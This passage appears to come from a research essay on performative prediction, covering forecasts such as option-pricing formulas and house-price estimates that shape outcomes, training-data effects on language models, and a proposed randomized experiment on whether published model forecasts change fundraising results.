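A better version would put the information in the prompt. The researcher could give the model the textbook, state that a public lottery decided whether the publisher would release it, and compare the predictions for the two results. The lottery result doesn't depend on the state of fusion research, so any difference would be closer to the model's estimate of the effect of publication, though still only an estimate. The original test is more useful as a measure of how easily new text changes a model's dated predictions, especially if the researcher also tries control books on other subjects and headlines about peace.

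### Forecasts that changed events

The best-known observed case comes from finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo, who found that the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders used it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* says that house price estimates on the property website Zillow directly affect what buyers pay.

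In both cases, many people used the same number to set the price it described. A page dated 2036 would usually have much less influence, since few readers could do anything about most of its stories and ten years of other events would come first. Predictions about bank failures, share prices and elections could have more influence, particularly if most people consulted the same few models.

Language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined a different effect, in which text about AI systems changes how a model trained on it behaves. Tice and colleagues demonstrated this effect in an experiment that did not involve anyone reading a forecast and acting on it. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so a model's own published output could plausibly affect its successors even if it arrived late in their training.

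No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model's forecasts change the events they describe. Researchers could have a model forecast whether each of 1,000 local fundraising campaigns will reach its target, and publish a random half of the forecasts. If 26 percent of the campaigns with published forecasts succeeded, compared with 20 percent of the rest, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. They would also have to analyse optimistic and pessimistic forecasts separately, because optimistic forecasts might attract donors and pessimistic ones drive them away, leaving the overall success rate unchanged.
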